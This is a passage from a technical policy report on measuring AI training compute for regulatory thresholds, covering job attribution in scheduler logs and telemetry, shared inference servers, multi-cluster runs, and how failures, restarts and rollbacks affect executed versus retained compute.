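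Supporters of model-level thresholds value them as a first filter. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that training compute correlates strongly with capability within a given type of model and is relatively easy to define and verify, and that a compute threshold spares smaller developers. Erben and colleagues add that thresholds should aim to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. Even Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets.

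That is a good defence of using a threshold to sort models whose totals differ tenfold. It is less useful to the example developer, whose total is above or below 10^25 depending on the rules. In the EU, following the annex is safest because the Commission bases its enforcement on it.

### The records each item needs

Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that describes each activity, its purpose, how its compute was calculated and the reasons for any exemption. Itemising would also help a developer in the EU, because the European Commission has warned that its list of exceptions may change. With separate entries, the developer could recalculate its total without reconstructing old jobs.

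Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. This allowance is too large near a threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for example, a developer that tracked 9 × 10^24 could have used up to 1.12 × 10^25 in all.

| Work | Record needed to include or exclude it |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Generation jobs, the model they used, and the dataset they produced; proof of publication if the developer claims that the data is public |
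| Discarded samples | Number of tokens generated before filtering |
| Discarded branches | The checkpoint each job loaded and saved, traced to the released model |
| Training a teacher model | The teacher's own compute total, and a list of the models it taught |
| Training a reward model | Separate operation counts for each model in a shared job |
| Evaluations | What the team used the scores for, especially any choice of checkpoint or data |
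| Failed experiments | Whether a person or a program used the results |
| Recomputation | The setting in each job's configuration, including which layers it covered |
| Merged weights | The checkpoints that went into the merge, and the training history of each |

Most of this information has to come from job metadata, and some of it doesn't exist when a job runs. An engineer can't label a job as part of a discarded branch when it starts, because the team may not choose between branches until weeks later. The developer should therefore keep every branch in its provisional total until it chooses which version to release.

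## Matching jobs and shared machines to a run

Once a developer has decided which work counts toward a model, it has to find the jobs that did that work. It does this by matching entries in the scheduler log, the telemetry and the job metadata through fields they share, which database engineers call a join. The scheduler log links the other two records because it shares machine names and times with the telemetry and job numbers with the job metadata.

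### The join step by step

The developer exports every job in the accounting period from the scheduler log, with its start, end and machines. It selects the telemetry for the chips that each job held between those times, converts the readings to FLOP, and uses the job number to look up a run identifier in the metadata. It then adds up the jobs in each run and compares the hours of all jobs with the cluster's capacity. In plain pseudocode:

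```
for each job in the scheduler log:
    job_hours = 0
    job_flop  = 0
    for each chip the job held:
        hours = part of the job's time inside the accounting period
        use   = average utilisation of that chip in those hours
        job_hours = job_hours + hours
        job_flop  = job_flop + hours × 3600 × peak_speed × use
    run = run identifier in the job's metadata
    if there is no identifier:
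        run = "unattributed"
    add job_hours and job_flop to the totals for that run

capacity = number of chips × hours in the accounting period
no_job   = capacity − hours of all jobs
```

Utilisation here means a share of peak speed, such as OFU. The identifier can also name a purpose other than training, such as serving customers.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the accounting period is 40 days. The cluster's capacity over that period is 9.6 million chip-hours. The scheduler log lists six jobs.

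| Job | Run identifier | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | lm-7 | 8,000 | 400 | 3,200,000 | 40% | 4.61 × 10^24 |
| 102 | lm-7 | 8,000 | 300 | 2,400,000 | 40% | 3.46 × 10^24 |
| 103 | image-2 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 30% | 1.08 × 10^24 |
| 104 | none | 6,000 | 250 | 1,500,000 | 40% | 2.16 × 10^24 |
| 105 | customers | 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 | 10% | 1.1 × 10^23 |
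| 106 | lm-7-tests | 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 20% | 7 × 10^22 |

The run lm-7 comes to 8.06 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If job 104 also belongs to it, the total is 1.02 × 10^25.

The six jobs account for 8.5 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.1 million with no job. Suppose the chips were under repair for 300,000 of those hours and idle for 600,000. For the remaining 200,000, telemetry shows that the chips were busy although the scheduler had not assigned them to anyone, perhaps because engineers logged in to the machines directly. Including job 104 brings the cluster's unattributed compute to 1.7 million chip-hours.

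In the Perlmutter study, Cankur and colleagues followed the first half of this procedure by assigning each telemetry reading to the job running on that machine at the time. The match is unambiguous because each job on Perlmutter gets whole machines. Where jobs share machines, an analyst also has to know which chips each job held. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that exports job records from the Slurm scheduler, lists fields for a job's machines and the resources it received, but none for the individual chips. Operators of shared machines should therefore have each job record its chips' serial numbers when it starts.

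### Getting complete records from the scheduler

An export made with Slurm's default settings can leave out a large part of a run, and nearly all the omissions make the total too low.

- **Chips.** According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, Slurm tracks processors, memory and machines by default, but not GPUs. An operator has to add them to the list.
- **Scope.** The export command shows an ordinary user only that user's own jobs, from the current day and the current cluster.
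- **Repeated job numbers.** If the scheduler put a job back in the queue and ran it again under the same number, the command shows only the latest record unless the user asks for duplicates.
- **Age.** Operators can have Slurm delete job records after a set time, such as 12 months. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* adds that Slurm starts to drop new records if its database is out of service for too long.

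Omitting repeated job numbers could badly undercount a large run's compute. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta where the system automatically requeues a job under the same number after a failed hardware check ends it. A default export from such a cluster would contain only the last attempt.

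It is safer to find the remainder by adding up the job records, and to use Slurm's summary of the whole cluster only to check capacity and downtime. SchedMD's *sreport* describes how this summary divides total time into categories, including allocated, idle and down. "Allocated" includes time when machines stood idle under a reservation. In its reports by account, Slurm divides that idle time evenly among the accounts with access to the reservation, so an account can show usage when it ran nothing.

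Filtering jobs by their final state can also leave GPU hours out of the total. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s used only by one language-model project. Cancelled jobs used 73.5 per cent of the GPU time, so an analyst who counted only jobs marked "completed" would have missed most of the project's compute. A cancelled job may have trained for days and saved its checkpoints before someone stopped it. For a legal total, a better example to follow is *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), which published records from four clusters and kept all the GPU jobs.

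### Labels at submission

A job number can't identify a run, because a long run needs many jobs. Meta's two clusters limit each job to seven days, so a month of pretraining appears in the log as at least five jobs. Kokolis and colleagues group such jobs into a "job run", meaning one or more scheduler jobs that belong to the same logical job. A developer can do the same by requiring engineers to label each job with its run when they submit it, or by working out the label afterwards.

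Slurm can label jobs with a workload characterization key (WCKey) and report usage by key. An option described in SchedMD's *Resource Limits* stops users from running jobs under keys they aren't authorized to use. This prevents one team from attributing its work to another team's run, but users can still choose the wrong key from those they are allowed to use. Operators can also give each user a default key, but then a job that its owner forgot to label looks labeled. In the SchedMD support ticket *Guidance for the use of TrackWCKey*, an administrator describes the key as a tag that users "may or may not attach to their jobs".

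A developer that wants to enforce run identifiers should have the scheduler reject any job without a valid one. Slurm and Kubernetes, which many AI clusters use to place work on machines, both let operators add such a check.

Even then, the label's accuracy depends on what the engineer chose. Engineers often start a new project by copying an old script, including its label. Someone may also reserve machines for a week under one label and run three different programs on them. Submission labels also omit any work that bypasses the scheduler and any purpose the team decides on after submitting the job.

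### Labels inferred afterwards

Slurm stores each job's submission command and working folder, and it can store the full script if the operator enables this. Analysts can combine these records with file paths, checkpoints and activity patterns to work out what a job was for.

*OmniPilot* (2026) shows how little basic job records reveal. Its researchers searched the history of 500,000 Slurm jobs for ones that ran software like vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and could identify only 903. The database recorded utilisation and whether the job ended normally, but not the model or the number of tokens. Some of the other jobs probably had nothing to do with language models, which may partly explain the low count. The researchers also chose not to read users' scripts, to protect privacy. A company can read its own employees' scripts, so it should be able to identify more of the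 relevant jobs.

Earlier studies cited by Cankur and colleagues used activity patterns to group jobs that ran the same application. That isn't enough to identify a run, because five branches of one model have nearly the same pattern.

Checkpoints are the best evidence of which run a job belongs to. If job 104 loaded the last checkpoint that job 102 saved, it belongs to lm-7 and the developer has to notify the Commission. If job 104 loaded no checkpoint and saved to a new folder, it probably started a separate run of 2.16 × 10^24 FLOP. This method fails when engineers copy or rename checkpoints without keeping a record. It can also give the wrong answer for jobs that generate synthetic data, because they load one model's checkpoint to produce training data for another. For those jobs, the developer has to trace the data files instead.

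The sensible policy is to require labels when jobs are submitted, then check them against checkpoints and data paths. If a label doesn't match, someone should ask the engineer who ran the job and record the answer in a way that keeps both the old and new labels. Slurm's comment field isn't enough on its own, because administrators can edit it after the job.

### What an unattributed remainder can hide

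Whether a remainder matters depends on how close the known runs are to a threshold. If a run has used K operations so far and the threshold is T, the remainder would have to contain at least

(T − K) / (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

chip-hours to push it over. For lm-7, the gap is 1.94 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that takes 1.34 million chip-hours, and even at full speed it takes 540,000. The developer can therefore ignore the 200,000 busy hours that had no job when it compares lm-7 with the threshold, provided the chips didn't use a faster number format. It can't ignore job 104.

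A remainder can also contain all the training compute for a model that nobody submitted for review. K is then zero, so the run needs 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation to reach 10^25 FLOP, or 2.8 million at full speed. The invented cluster's 1.7 million unattributed hours are too few in either case. But a run can continue from one accounting period to the next. Five successive periods with 1.7 million unattributed hours each would add up to 8.5 million, which is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Developers should therefore keep a running total of the remainder across periods.

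The same percentage of unexplained chip-hours could conceal more training on a large cluster than on a small one. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7.9 per cent of a year's capacity on 10,000 chips and 0.8 per cent on 100,000. If the records leave 5 per cent of the hours unexplained, those hours could fit six such runs on the larger cluster at that utilisation, but not even one on the smaller. A run at the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP takes only 69,000 chip-hours, which is too few for any practical labelling system to rule out such a run from the unexplained hours alone.

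Checking the largest unlabelled jobs first would save effort, and in some clusters it would account for almost all the GPU time. In Kalos, a cluster at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, jobs on at least 256 GPUs used more than 96 per cent of the GPU time, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*. Most jobs there ran on a single GPU, but together they used less than 2 per cent of the time. In PAI, a cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba that ran a wider mix of work, single-GPU jobs used over 68 per cent.

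Meta's research clusters also ran a mix of jobs, 4 million of them over 11 months, using more than 150 million A100-hours. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1 per cent of the total and used 12 per cent of GPU resources. If that share held for the whole period, smaller jobs used about 130 million A100-hours, or almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 per cent of peak speed. That compute was spread over many projects, and nothing suggests that one model used most of it. But an auditor who checked only the 4,000-GPU jobs would have missed compute equal to almost three times the EU threshold.

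Small jobs also need attention because a developer can generate synthetic text on thousands of separate machines, each running its own job, whereas a pretraining run requires thousands of chips working together. Sorting jobs by size would put the synthetic text generation at the bottom of the list, although the European Commission counts it.

### Final runs and experiments

Most of a model developer's compute outside final training runs has an innocent explanation. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 compute spending between final training runs and other work. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which puts 2024 spending at $2 billion for research and $5 billion for research and training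 together.

It then estimated the cost of the final run for each model OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it worked from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. For the other models, it started from estimates of training compute. Together, the final runs cost around $500 million. The remaining 90 per cent of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

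In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put OpenAI's share more exactly at 9.6 per cent. They made the same calculation for two Chinese developers that had published accounts before going public.

| Company | Research and training compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

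Three very different companies show the same general pattern, which makes it believable, but the individual figures are rough. If OpenAI's research cost had been $1 billion in 2024, its share would rise to 12 per cent. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. They also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

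These are shares of spending, but thresholds are set in operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because they fail more often and leave machines idle between runs. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17.5 per cent of the operations, compared with 9.6 per cent of the spending.

Either share means a developer can't put everything outside the final run under a single label like "research". At $2 per H100-hour, the price Epoch AI treats as typical, OpenAI's $4.5 billion of other work would have bought about 2.3 billion chip-hours. Even at 20 per cent utilisation, that is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 160 times the EU threshold. An engineer could train a large model under the research label without making the totals look unusual.

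It also means that the remainder test is much less useful at the largest companies. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the same price and 40 per cent utilisation, which was 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. It would be about 0.03 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that, by Epoch AI's count, the company has committed to spend on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers. No company is likely to account for its chips precisely enough to notice a gap of this size. For developers on that scale, requiring a label on every job and checking large or repeated jobs is more useful than subtracting known runs from capacity.

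### Shared machines and chips

So far each chip has belonged to one job at a time. When several jobs share a machine but hold different chips, the join still works as long as the records identify the chips. When the scheduler allocates whole machines, a job may hold chips it never uses. On Perlmutter, where each machine has four GPUs, 85 per cent of jobs ran on a single machine. In 12 per cent of the jobs with four GPUs, three of the four were idle throughout.

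When a job is assigned four chips but uses only one, multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent gives a total four times too high if the busy chip really averaged 40 per cent. Measuring each chip separately removes the error, because the idle chips add nothing. The error returns if an analyst multiplies the busy chip's average utilisation by the hours of all four.

Some data-centre chips can also be split into isolated parts, each with its own arithmetic units and memory. The counters can then usually report on each part, so the developer can treat it as a small chip. If programs take turns on the whole chip, the counters give only their combined activity. SchedMD warns that Slurm's accounts can easily exceed actual use when the scheduler is allowed to place several jobs on the same resources. For example, two jobs that share a chip for 10 hours may be recorded as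 20 chip-hours.

The developer could divide the measured activity according to the operation counts that the programs log. If the programs log nothing, the developer can count the full amount toward each run when checking a threshold. This overstates both runs' compute, but seldom by much, because a large training run normally needs all of a chip's memory and rarely shares the chip. Slurm's energy figures don't help divide the work, because SchedMD says they reflect a job's real consumption only when the job was the only one on its machines.

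### Servers that supply several runs

The largest sharing problem comes from inference servers that answer requests from other programs. A developer may keep one pool of servers to generate synthetic text or score answers for several runs. The scheduler log then shows one long job with one label, regardless of which runs the pool served.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 chips, again with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, spends 1,000 hours generating private training text for two models, X and Y. The servers run a model with 100 billion parameters and average 10 per cent utilisation, so they perform 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. X uses the pool alone for 600 hours, Y uses it alone for 200, and they share it for the other 200. Their requests differ:

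- For X, the servers read 1 trillion tokens of prompts and write 8 trillion. Utilisation is 6 per cent while X is alone.
- For Y, they read 5 trillion tokens and write 4 trillion. Utilisation is 16 per cent while Y is alone, and also while the two share the pool.

Now let Y have another 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The developer could divide the pool's work in at least four ways.

| Allocation rule | Share for X (FLOP) | Share for Y (FLOP) | Total for Y (FLOP) |
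|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use, with shared hours split equally | 2.52 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^24 | 9.58 × 10^24 |
| Tokens written | 2.40 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^24 | 9.70 × 10^24 |
| Measured activity, with shared hours split equally | 1.87 × 10^24 | 1.73 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| All tokens, read and written | 1.80 × 10^24 | 1.80 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |

Y is below the EU threshold under the first two rules and above it under the others. Allocation by time is the simplest rule, and it suits billing because a customer who reserves a server prevents others from using it. But it measures arithmetic poorly, because an hour at 6 per cent utilisation counts the same as an hour at 16 per cent. Counting only generated tokens leaves out the prompts, although the model performs about as much arithmetic for each prompt token as for each generated one.

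Measured activity gives a much closer estimate. It is least reliable during the shared hours, when the servers process requests from X and Y in the same batch and the counters don't separate the two. Splitting those hours equally happens to cause little error here, but it would be badly wrong if one run sent nearly all the requests.

Counting all tokens is the best rule when the servers log the run identifier with every request. If the pool serves several models, the developer has to weight each token by the model's active parameters. Servers also often reuse saved results for prompts that begin with the same text, and the developer shouldn't count the tokens they skipped. Very long passages need extra weight because attention takes more compute per token in them. The developer can then scale the shares to add up to the total from the hardware counters, which also distributes small overheads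 such as padding.

It should choose the rule before the work begins. Otherwise it could pick the lowest figure for each model, 1.80 × 10^24 for X and 1.08 × 10^24 for Y, which would leave 20 per cent of the pool's compute attributed to neither model.

Dividing the work also assumes that each model trains on its own text. If X and Y both train on all of it, the whole 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP contributed to each of them, so under the Commission's rules the developer should probably count the full amount toward each model. The two totals would then add up to more compute than the cluster performed. That is acceptable for a threshold that applies to each model, but the developer has to keep these totals separate from the figures it compares with capacity.

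### Runs across several sites and accounts

Large runs increasingly use more than one cluster, so no single cluster's records give the run's total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the training runs for GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each used several clusters.

Slurm can collect records from several clusters in one database. The developer has to include the cluster's name in the join, because two clusters can give the same number to different jobs, and check that each user name refers to the same person on every cluster. When operators link clusters so that a job can run on any of them, the database may hold more than one record for the same job, which is one of the few errors that can make a total too high.

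These methods don't cover machines that report to a different system. A team may train on the company's own cluster and rent extra chips from two cloud companies under three accounts, each with its own job numbers and billing periods. To combine these records, the developer must issue a central identifier for each run and attach it to every job, wherever the job runs. The developer also needs a list of all its clusters and accounts, because usage under a missing account won't appear as an unattributed remainder in any other account.

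A compute total can easily omit some of a company's hardware, as Z.ai's accounts show. The company rents most of its compute but also owns and leases some equipment. Denain and Wu point out that the research figure in its share prospectus covers only fees paid to outside compute services, and that the prospectus gives no separate figure for research on its own machines.

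## Preemption, failures and restarts

Large training jobs stop often. A chip or network card fails, the program hangs, or an engineer halts the job to change its code. The scheduler may also preempt the job, removing it to make room for another. After most of these stops, the cluster repeats some arithmetic and leaves chips idle for some time, so a developer that adds up a run's jobs will overstate the compute that went into the finished model.

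### What happens when a job stops

The chips in a large training job exchange results at every step, so one failure usually halts all of them and erases the training progress since the last checkpoint. Software or staff then have to notice the failure, stop the remaining processes, replace the faulty machine and restart the program. The chips must also reconnect to each other, which took 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs according to a measurement cited in *FFTrainer* (2025). The program then loads the checkpoint and repeats the lost steps.

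Scheduler logs record preemptions, failures and restarts in different ways. Some clusters put the job back in the queue under its old job ID, while on others a script or an engineer submits a new job with a new ID. Some programs restart on the same machines without ending the job, so the log shows one long job. A job that restarts in place keeps its machines even while they are idle, but other teams can use the machines that a queued job has released.

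Suppose a job fails after every 4 hours of running. Each failure loses 15 minutes of work, and restarting takes another 15 minutes. Each 4.25-hour cycle then includes 4 hours of arithmetic but yields 3.75 hours of progress. Executed compute (every operation the machines performed for the run) is 6.7 per cent above retained compute (the operations whose results survive in the final model). The reserved chip-hours are 13.3 per cent above what the progress required.

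In general, if a job runs for F hours between failures, loses r hours of work each time and takes s hours to restart, then

executed compute / retained compute = F / (F − r)

reserved chip-hours / chip-hours of progress = (F + s) / (F − r).

The example run needs 5.06 million chip-hours without interruptions. With these failures it would stop about 165 times and take 29.1 days instead of 25.7.

| Total | Example run | Record that gives it |
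|---|---|---|
| Reserved chip-hours | 5.73 million | Scheduler log, including every attempt |
| Executed compute | 7.68 × 10^24 FLOP | Hardware counters for every attempt, or every step in the training logs, including repeats |
| Retained compute | 7.20 × 10^24 FLOP | Number of tokens behind the final checkpoint, multiplied by 6P |

A developer that multiplied 5.73 million chip-hours by the 40 per cent utilisation it achieves while training would get 8.16 × 10^24 FLOP, which is higher than either compute total. The utilisation figure has to cover the same hours as the chip-hours, which include restarts. Average utilisation over all those hours is 37.6 per cent, which gives the executed total.

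If a counter inside the training program saves its running total in each checkpoint, the total returns to the value in the last checkpoint after a failure, so the final total measures retained compute. If a separate system adds up every step it receives, its total measures executed compute.

The amount of repeated work depends mostly on how often the program saves. Failures come on average halfway between two checkpoints, so losing 15 minutes corresponds to saving every half hour. Saving more often reduces the loss but can interrupt training. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by the company whose software managed the cluster in question, uses a standard formula for the best compromise:

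best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between failures).

Saves on that cluster took about 18 seconds during most of training. With failures every 4 hours, the best interval between saves would be 12 minutes. Each failure would then lose 6 minutes of work on average, and executed compute would be 2.6 per cent above retained compute.

Newer methods reduce the loss further. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint in the machines' own memory at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. *R2CC* (2025) keeps a job running on a backup connection when a network card fails, although its test of training quality used a small model on three servers. In Bamboo, an approach listed in *PHOENIX* (2026), machines duplicate some of the work so that training can continue after a failure. The duplicated work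 raises executed compute above retained compute even in a run that never fails.

### How often large runs stop

Published figures suggest that one stop every 4 hours is realistic for a run on thousands of chips.

| Run | Chips | Stops | Average time between stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 6,144 | 103 in 20.2 days | 4.7 hours |
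| Mixture-of-experts model (ByteDance) | 9,600 | 125 in about a month | about 6 hours |
| Dense model (ByteDance) | 9,600 | 175 in about three months | about 12 hours |
| Solar Open (Upstage) | 480 | 23 in 1,294 hours | 56 hours |

The rows count slightly different things. Meta's 419 interruptions, as cited by Lablup, were all unexpected. Wan and colleagues give an interval of 2.78 hours between interruptions for the same run, which implies about 466 interruptions, probably including planned ones. ByteDance's figures include stops to change the code, which made up 17 per cent of about 55,000 incidents across its platform in three months. Hangs made up another 10 per cent. One job on 1,000 GPUs restarted so often that it consisted of 28 separate runs in 10 days.

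Failure rates can vary considerably even between clusters of the same design. In older data from Meta's two research clusters, which shared a design, Kokolis and colleagues found 6.5 failures per thousand machine-days on one and 2.34 on the other. At those rates, a job on 8,192 chips would fail about every 3.6 hours on the first cluster and every 10 hours on the second. Their separate figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs implies a failure rate more than three times the higher of those two, so these estimates are rough even for these clusters.

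Jobs can also be stopped by preemption, even when their own machines are working. The scheduler on Meta's clusters could preempt a job once it had run for two hours, and it preempted 10 per cent of all jobs on the larger cluster. One 1,024-GPU job failed and went back into the queue 35 times, which led to 548 preemptions of other jobs. The work those other jobs had to repeat then appears in their own totals, and they may be generating data or running experiments for a different model.

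Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of lost time. The company measures goodput, the share of a run's total duration spent on steps retained in the final model. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days with a goodput of 77.0 per cent, so about 121 hours did not advance the model. The company used the cluster for other purposes during 41 of those hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes, and at that length 103 recoveries would account for roughly 17 of the other 80 hours. The remaining 63 hours went to repeated steps and to recoveries that took much longer than the median, but the report doesn't give separate figures for the two. If all 63 hours went to repeated steps, executed compute would be about 16 per cent above retained compute. A developer therefore can't calculate its executed compute from goodput alone.

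Beam also trained slowly after each restart. Utilisation typically took 34 minutes to return to 90 per cent of its normal level, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. As a result, MFU averaged 18 per cent over the steps the machines ran, compared with 21 per cent in steady operation.

An outsider who ignored these interruptions would badly overestimate the run's compute. Multiplying all 3.23 million chip-hours by the steady 21 per cent gives 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the average of 18 per cent and the goodput of 77 per cent reduces this to 3.6 × 10^24. The 6PD formula, with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24. Rounding in the published figures may explain part of the remaining gap.

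A correction like this depends on how the company defines its measure. Wan and colleagues report an effective training time ratio of up to 97 per cent for the dense model. The name suggests something close to goodput, but papers define the ratio differently. Kokolis and colleagues include time spent waiting in the queue, while *LayerCheck* (2026) includes only training, saving checkpoints and recovery. If a job released its machines while it waited, its chip-hours already exclude the queue, so multiplying them by a ratio that includes queueing would subtract the same time twice.

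### Linking the jobs in a run

To total a run's compute, the developer has to link every job that continued the run. Requeue records link attempts that share a job number. For jobs with different numbers, the developer can trace the checkpoint each one loaded and confirm the link by checking that the step counter continues from the same point.

Suppose a developer trains the example model on 20 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion. The run then takes 1.25 million steps and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep the table short, we assume the run stops only three times.

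| Job | Step of checkpoint loaded | Last step reached | Last checkpoint saved | Executed FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | none | 320,400 | 320,000 | 3.08 × 10^24 |
| 207 | 320,000 | 640,250 | 640,000 | 3.07 × 10^24 |
| 215 | 640,000 | 960,300 | 960,000 | 3.07 × 10^24 |
| 222 | 960,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 | 2.78 × 10^24 |

The developer should start from the released model and work backwards. Job 222 produced it from the checkpoint that job 215 saved at step 960,000, and the path continues back to job 201. The steps along this path add up to 1.25 million, which is the retained total. The jobs also ran 950 steps that the next job repeated, and these count only toward the executed total.

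Suppose an engineer copied the checkpoint at step 640,000 to a new folder before starting job 215, and nobody recorded the copy. There would then appear to be two runs in the records, one of 6.15 × 10^24 FLOP and one of 5.86 × 10^24. Both are well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although the model they produced is above it. If all three links were missing, the largest piece would be 3.08 × 10^24 FLOP.

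The step counter can reveal when a resumed job has been mistaken for a new run. A job whose first step is 640,001 must have a predecessor, so the developer should treat any such job as unattributed if its predecessor is unknown. Some programs load only the model's weights and restart the count from zero. In that case, a job whose first recorded error is low probably began from a trained model, because an untrained model predicts very badly.

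Two jobs that load the same checkpoint may be a failed attempt and its repeat, or two branches of the model. If they ran at the same time, they were branches. If one started after the other had crashed, it was probably a repeat, but the developer should check whether the settings or data changed.

Job names are a less reliable way to link attempts to a training run. Lablup grouped consecutive attempts with the same task name and found 12 chains of automatic retries, totalling 73 attempts. Eight of the chains never got training going again, including one that failed 30 times in a row after 25 hours of successful training. Only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand reached training. Most of these entries therefore have chip-hours but no training steps. Lablup reports that the failed chains used about 35 "GPU-hours", but also that this was 2.7 per cent of training time. The two figures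 are consistent only if the 35 hours are hours of whole-cluster use, which would be about 16,800 chip-hours.

A list of hardware faults will miss some restarts. Over 55 days, Lablup's hardware records contained 17 failure events, while the training software recorded 23 abnormal endings. Reflection AI had on-call staff enter every failure and restart in a shared logbook. Its software also timed each phase of the training program and tagged the entry with the current step. With records like these, a developer can separate repeated steps from loading and waiting without inferring them from job numbers.

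### Rollbacks and resizing

Engineers sometimes repeat training steps even when nothing has crashed. After a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error, they may return to a checkpoint from before the spike and skip the batches that seem to have caused it, or they may change the settings. After a code change, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps to check that the new code reproduces the earlier results exactly.

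One rollback can discard far more work than one crash. If the developer of the example run goes back 20,000 steps after a spike, it discards 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 16 hours of training. That is about 66 times the 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP discarded when a crash loses 15 minutes. A rollback also complicates the token count if the program then skips batches. After skipping 1,000 batches, its position in the dataset includes tokens it never trained on and so overstates the number it processed.

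Developers may also change the number of chips when they restart a run. Reflection AI used five different configurations of training chips during Beam's reinforcement learning without losing the model's state. An analyst who linked only jobs of the same size would count such a run as several. Adding up chip-hours job by job still works, but if a job changes size while it runs, the developer needs to know when each change happened.

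Utilisation can change at a restart too. Engineers at ByteDance used restarts to install faster code, and by the end of training MFU had risen 25 per cent from its initial level in the dense model's run and 58 per cent in the other run. Applying the first job's utilisation to every later job would have made the hardware-based totals too low.

### Spare machines and silent errors

Operators often keep spare machines ready so that they can restart a run quickly. Wan and colleagues calculate that a job on 1,024 machines can rely on 4 spares, which add 0.4 per cent to the chip-hours. The spares wait in a low-power mode and do no training.

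Reflection AI left 8 of the 72 chips in each rack out of the main training job and used them for lower-priority work until that job needed them. If a cloud company billed by the rack, its invoice would show 12.5 per cent more chip-hours than the training job used. Telemetry wouldn't show that these chips were spares, because some of them would have been busy. The developer needs the scheduler log to assign the spare chips' work to the right jobs.

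Faulty chips can also produce wrong results without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. Hardware counters record these operations as normal. An NVIDIA diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of such faults in ByteDance's clusters, and engineers there once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible. If engineers return to a checkpoint from before the corruption, the steps after that checkpoint drop out of the retained total. If nobody notices the fault, the bad updates stay in the model and count as retained compute.

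Looking for the fault also uses compute. ByteDance's system can run a reduced version of the training job on different groups of machines until it identifies the faulty one. In telemetry, these tests would look like training, although they add nothing to the model. They should rarely affect a total much, since only 1.23 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs required them.

In reinforcement learning, failures mostly destroy rollouts, the model's generated answers. About 80 per cent of the chips in Beam's reinforcement-learning job were used to generate answers. When a machine generating answers failed, the system restarted its unfinished answers from the original prompt. The program that updated the model saved a checkpoint every two steps, so after a failure there, the system had to repeat at most two steps. A developer that looked only for repeated step numbers would therefore miss most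 of the lost work.

### Whether repeated steps should count

Neither the European Commission's annex nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief mentions steps repeated after a failure. The "gradient checkpointing" that the Forum excludes is a form of recomputation unrelated to saved checkpoints. California's phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power" could cover the total with or without the repeated steps.

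The Commission's wording also supports both readings. Its general rule covers compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and steps wiped out by a crash didn't contribute. But the annex also includes any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and the lost steps did update the parameters before the crash. Taken literally, the annex's two formulas also include the repeated steps, because the hardware-based formula uses the total duration of use and the architecture-based formula uses the number of passes made during training.

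The argument for excluding repeated steps is that they don't make the model more capable. Suppose two developers train identical models with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of retained compute. One has a very reliable cluster, while the other suffers the failures described at the start of this section and executes 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. If repeats count, only the second developer has to notify the Commission, and only because its machines broke down more often. Both the Commission and the Forum already exempt recomputation, and the Forum's reason for excluding discarded branches would also apply to lost steps.

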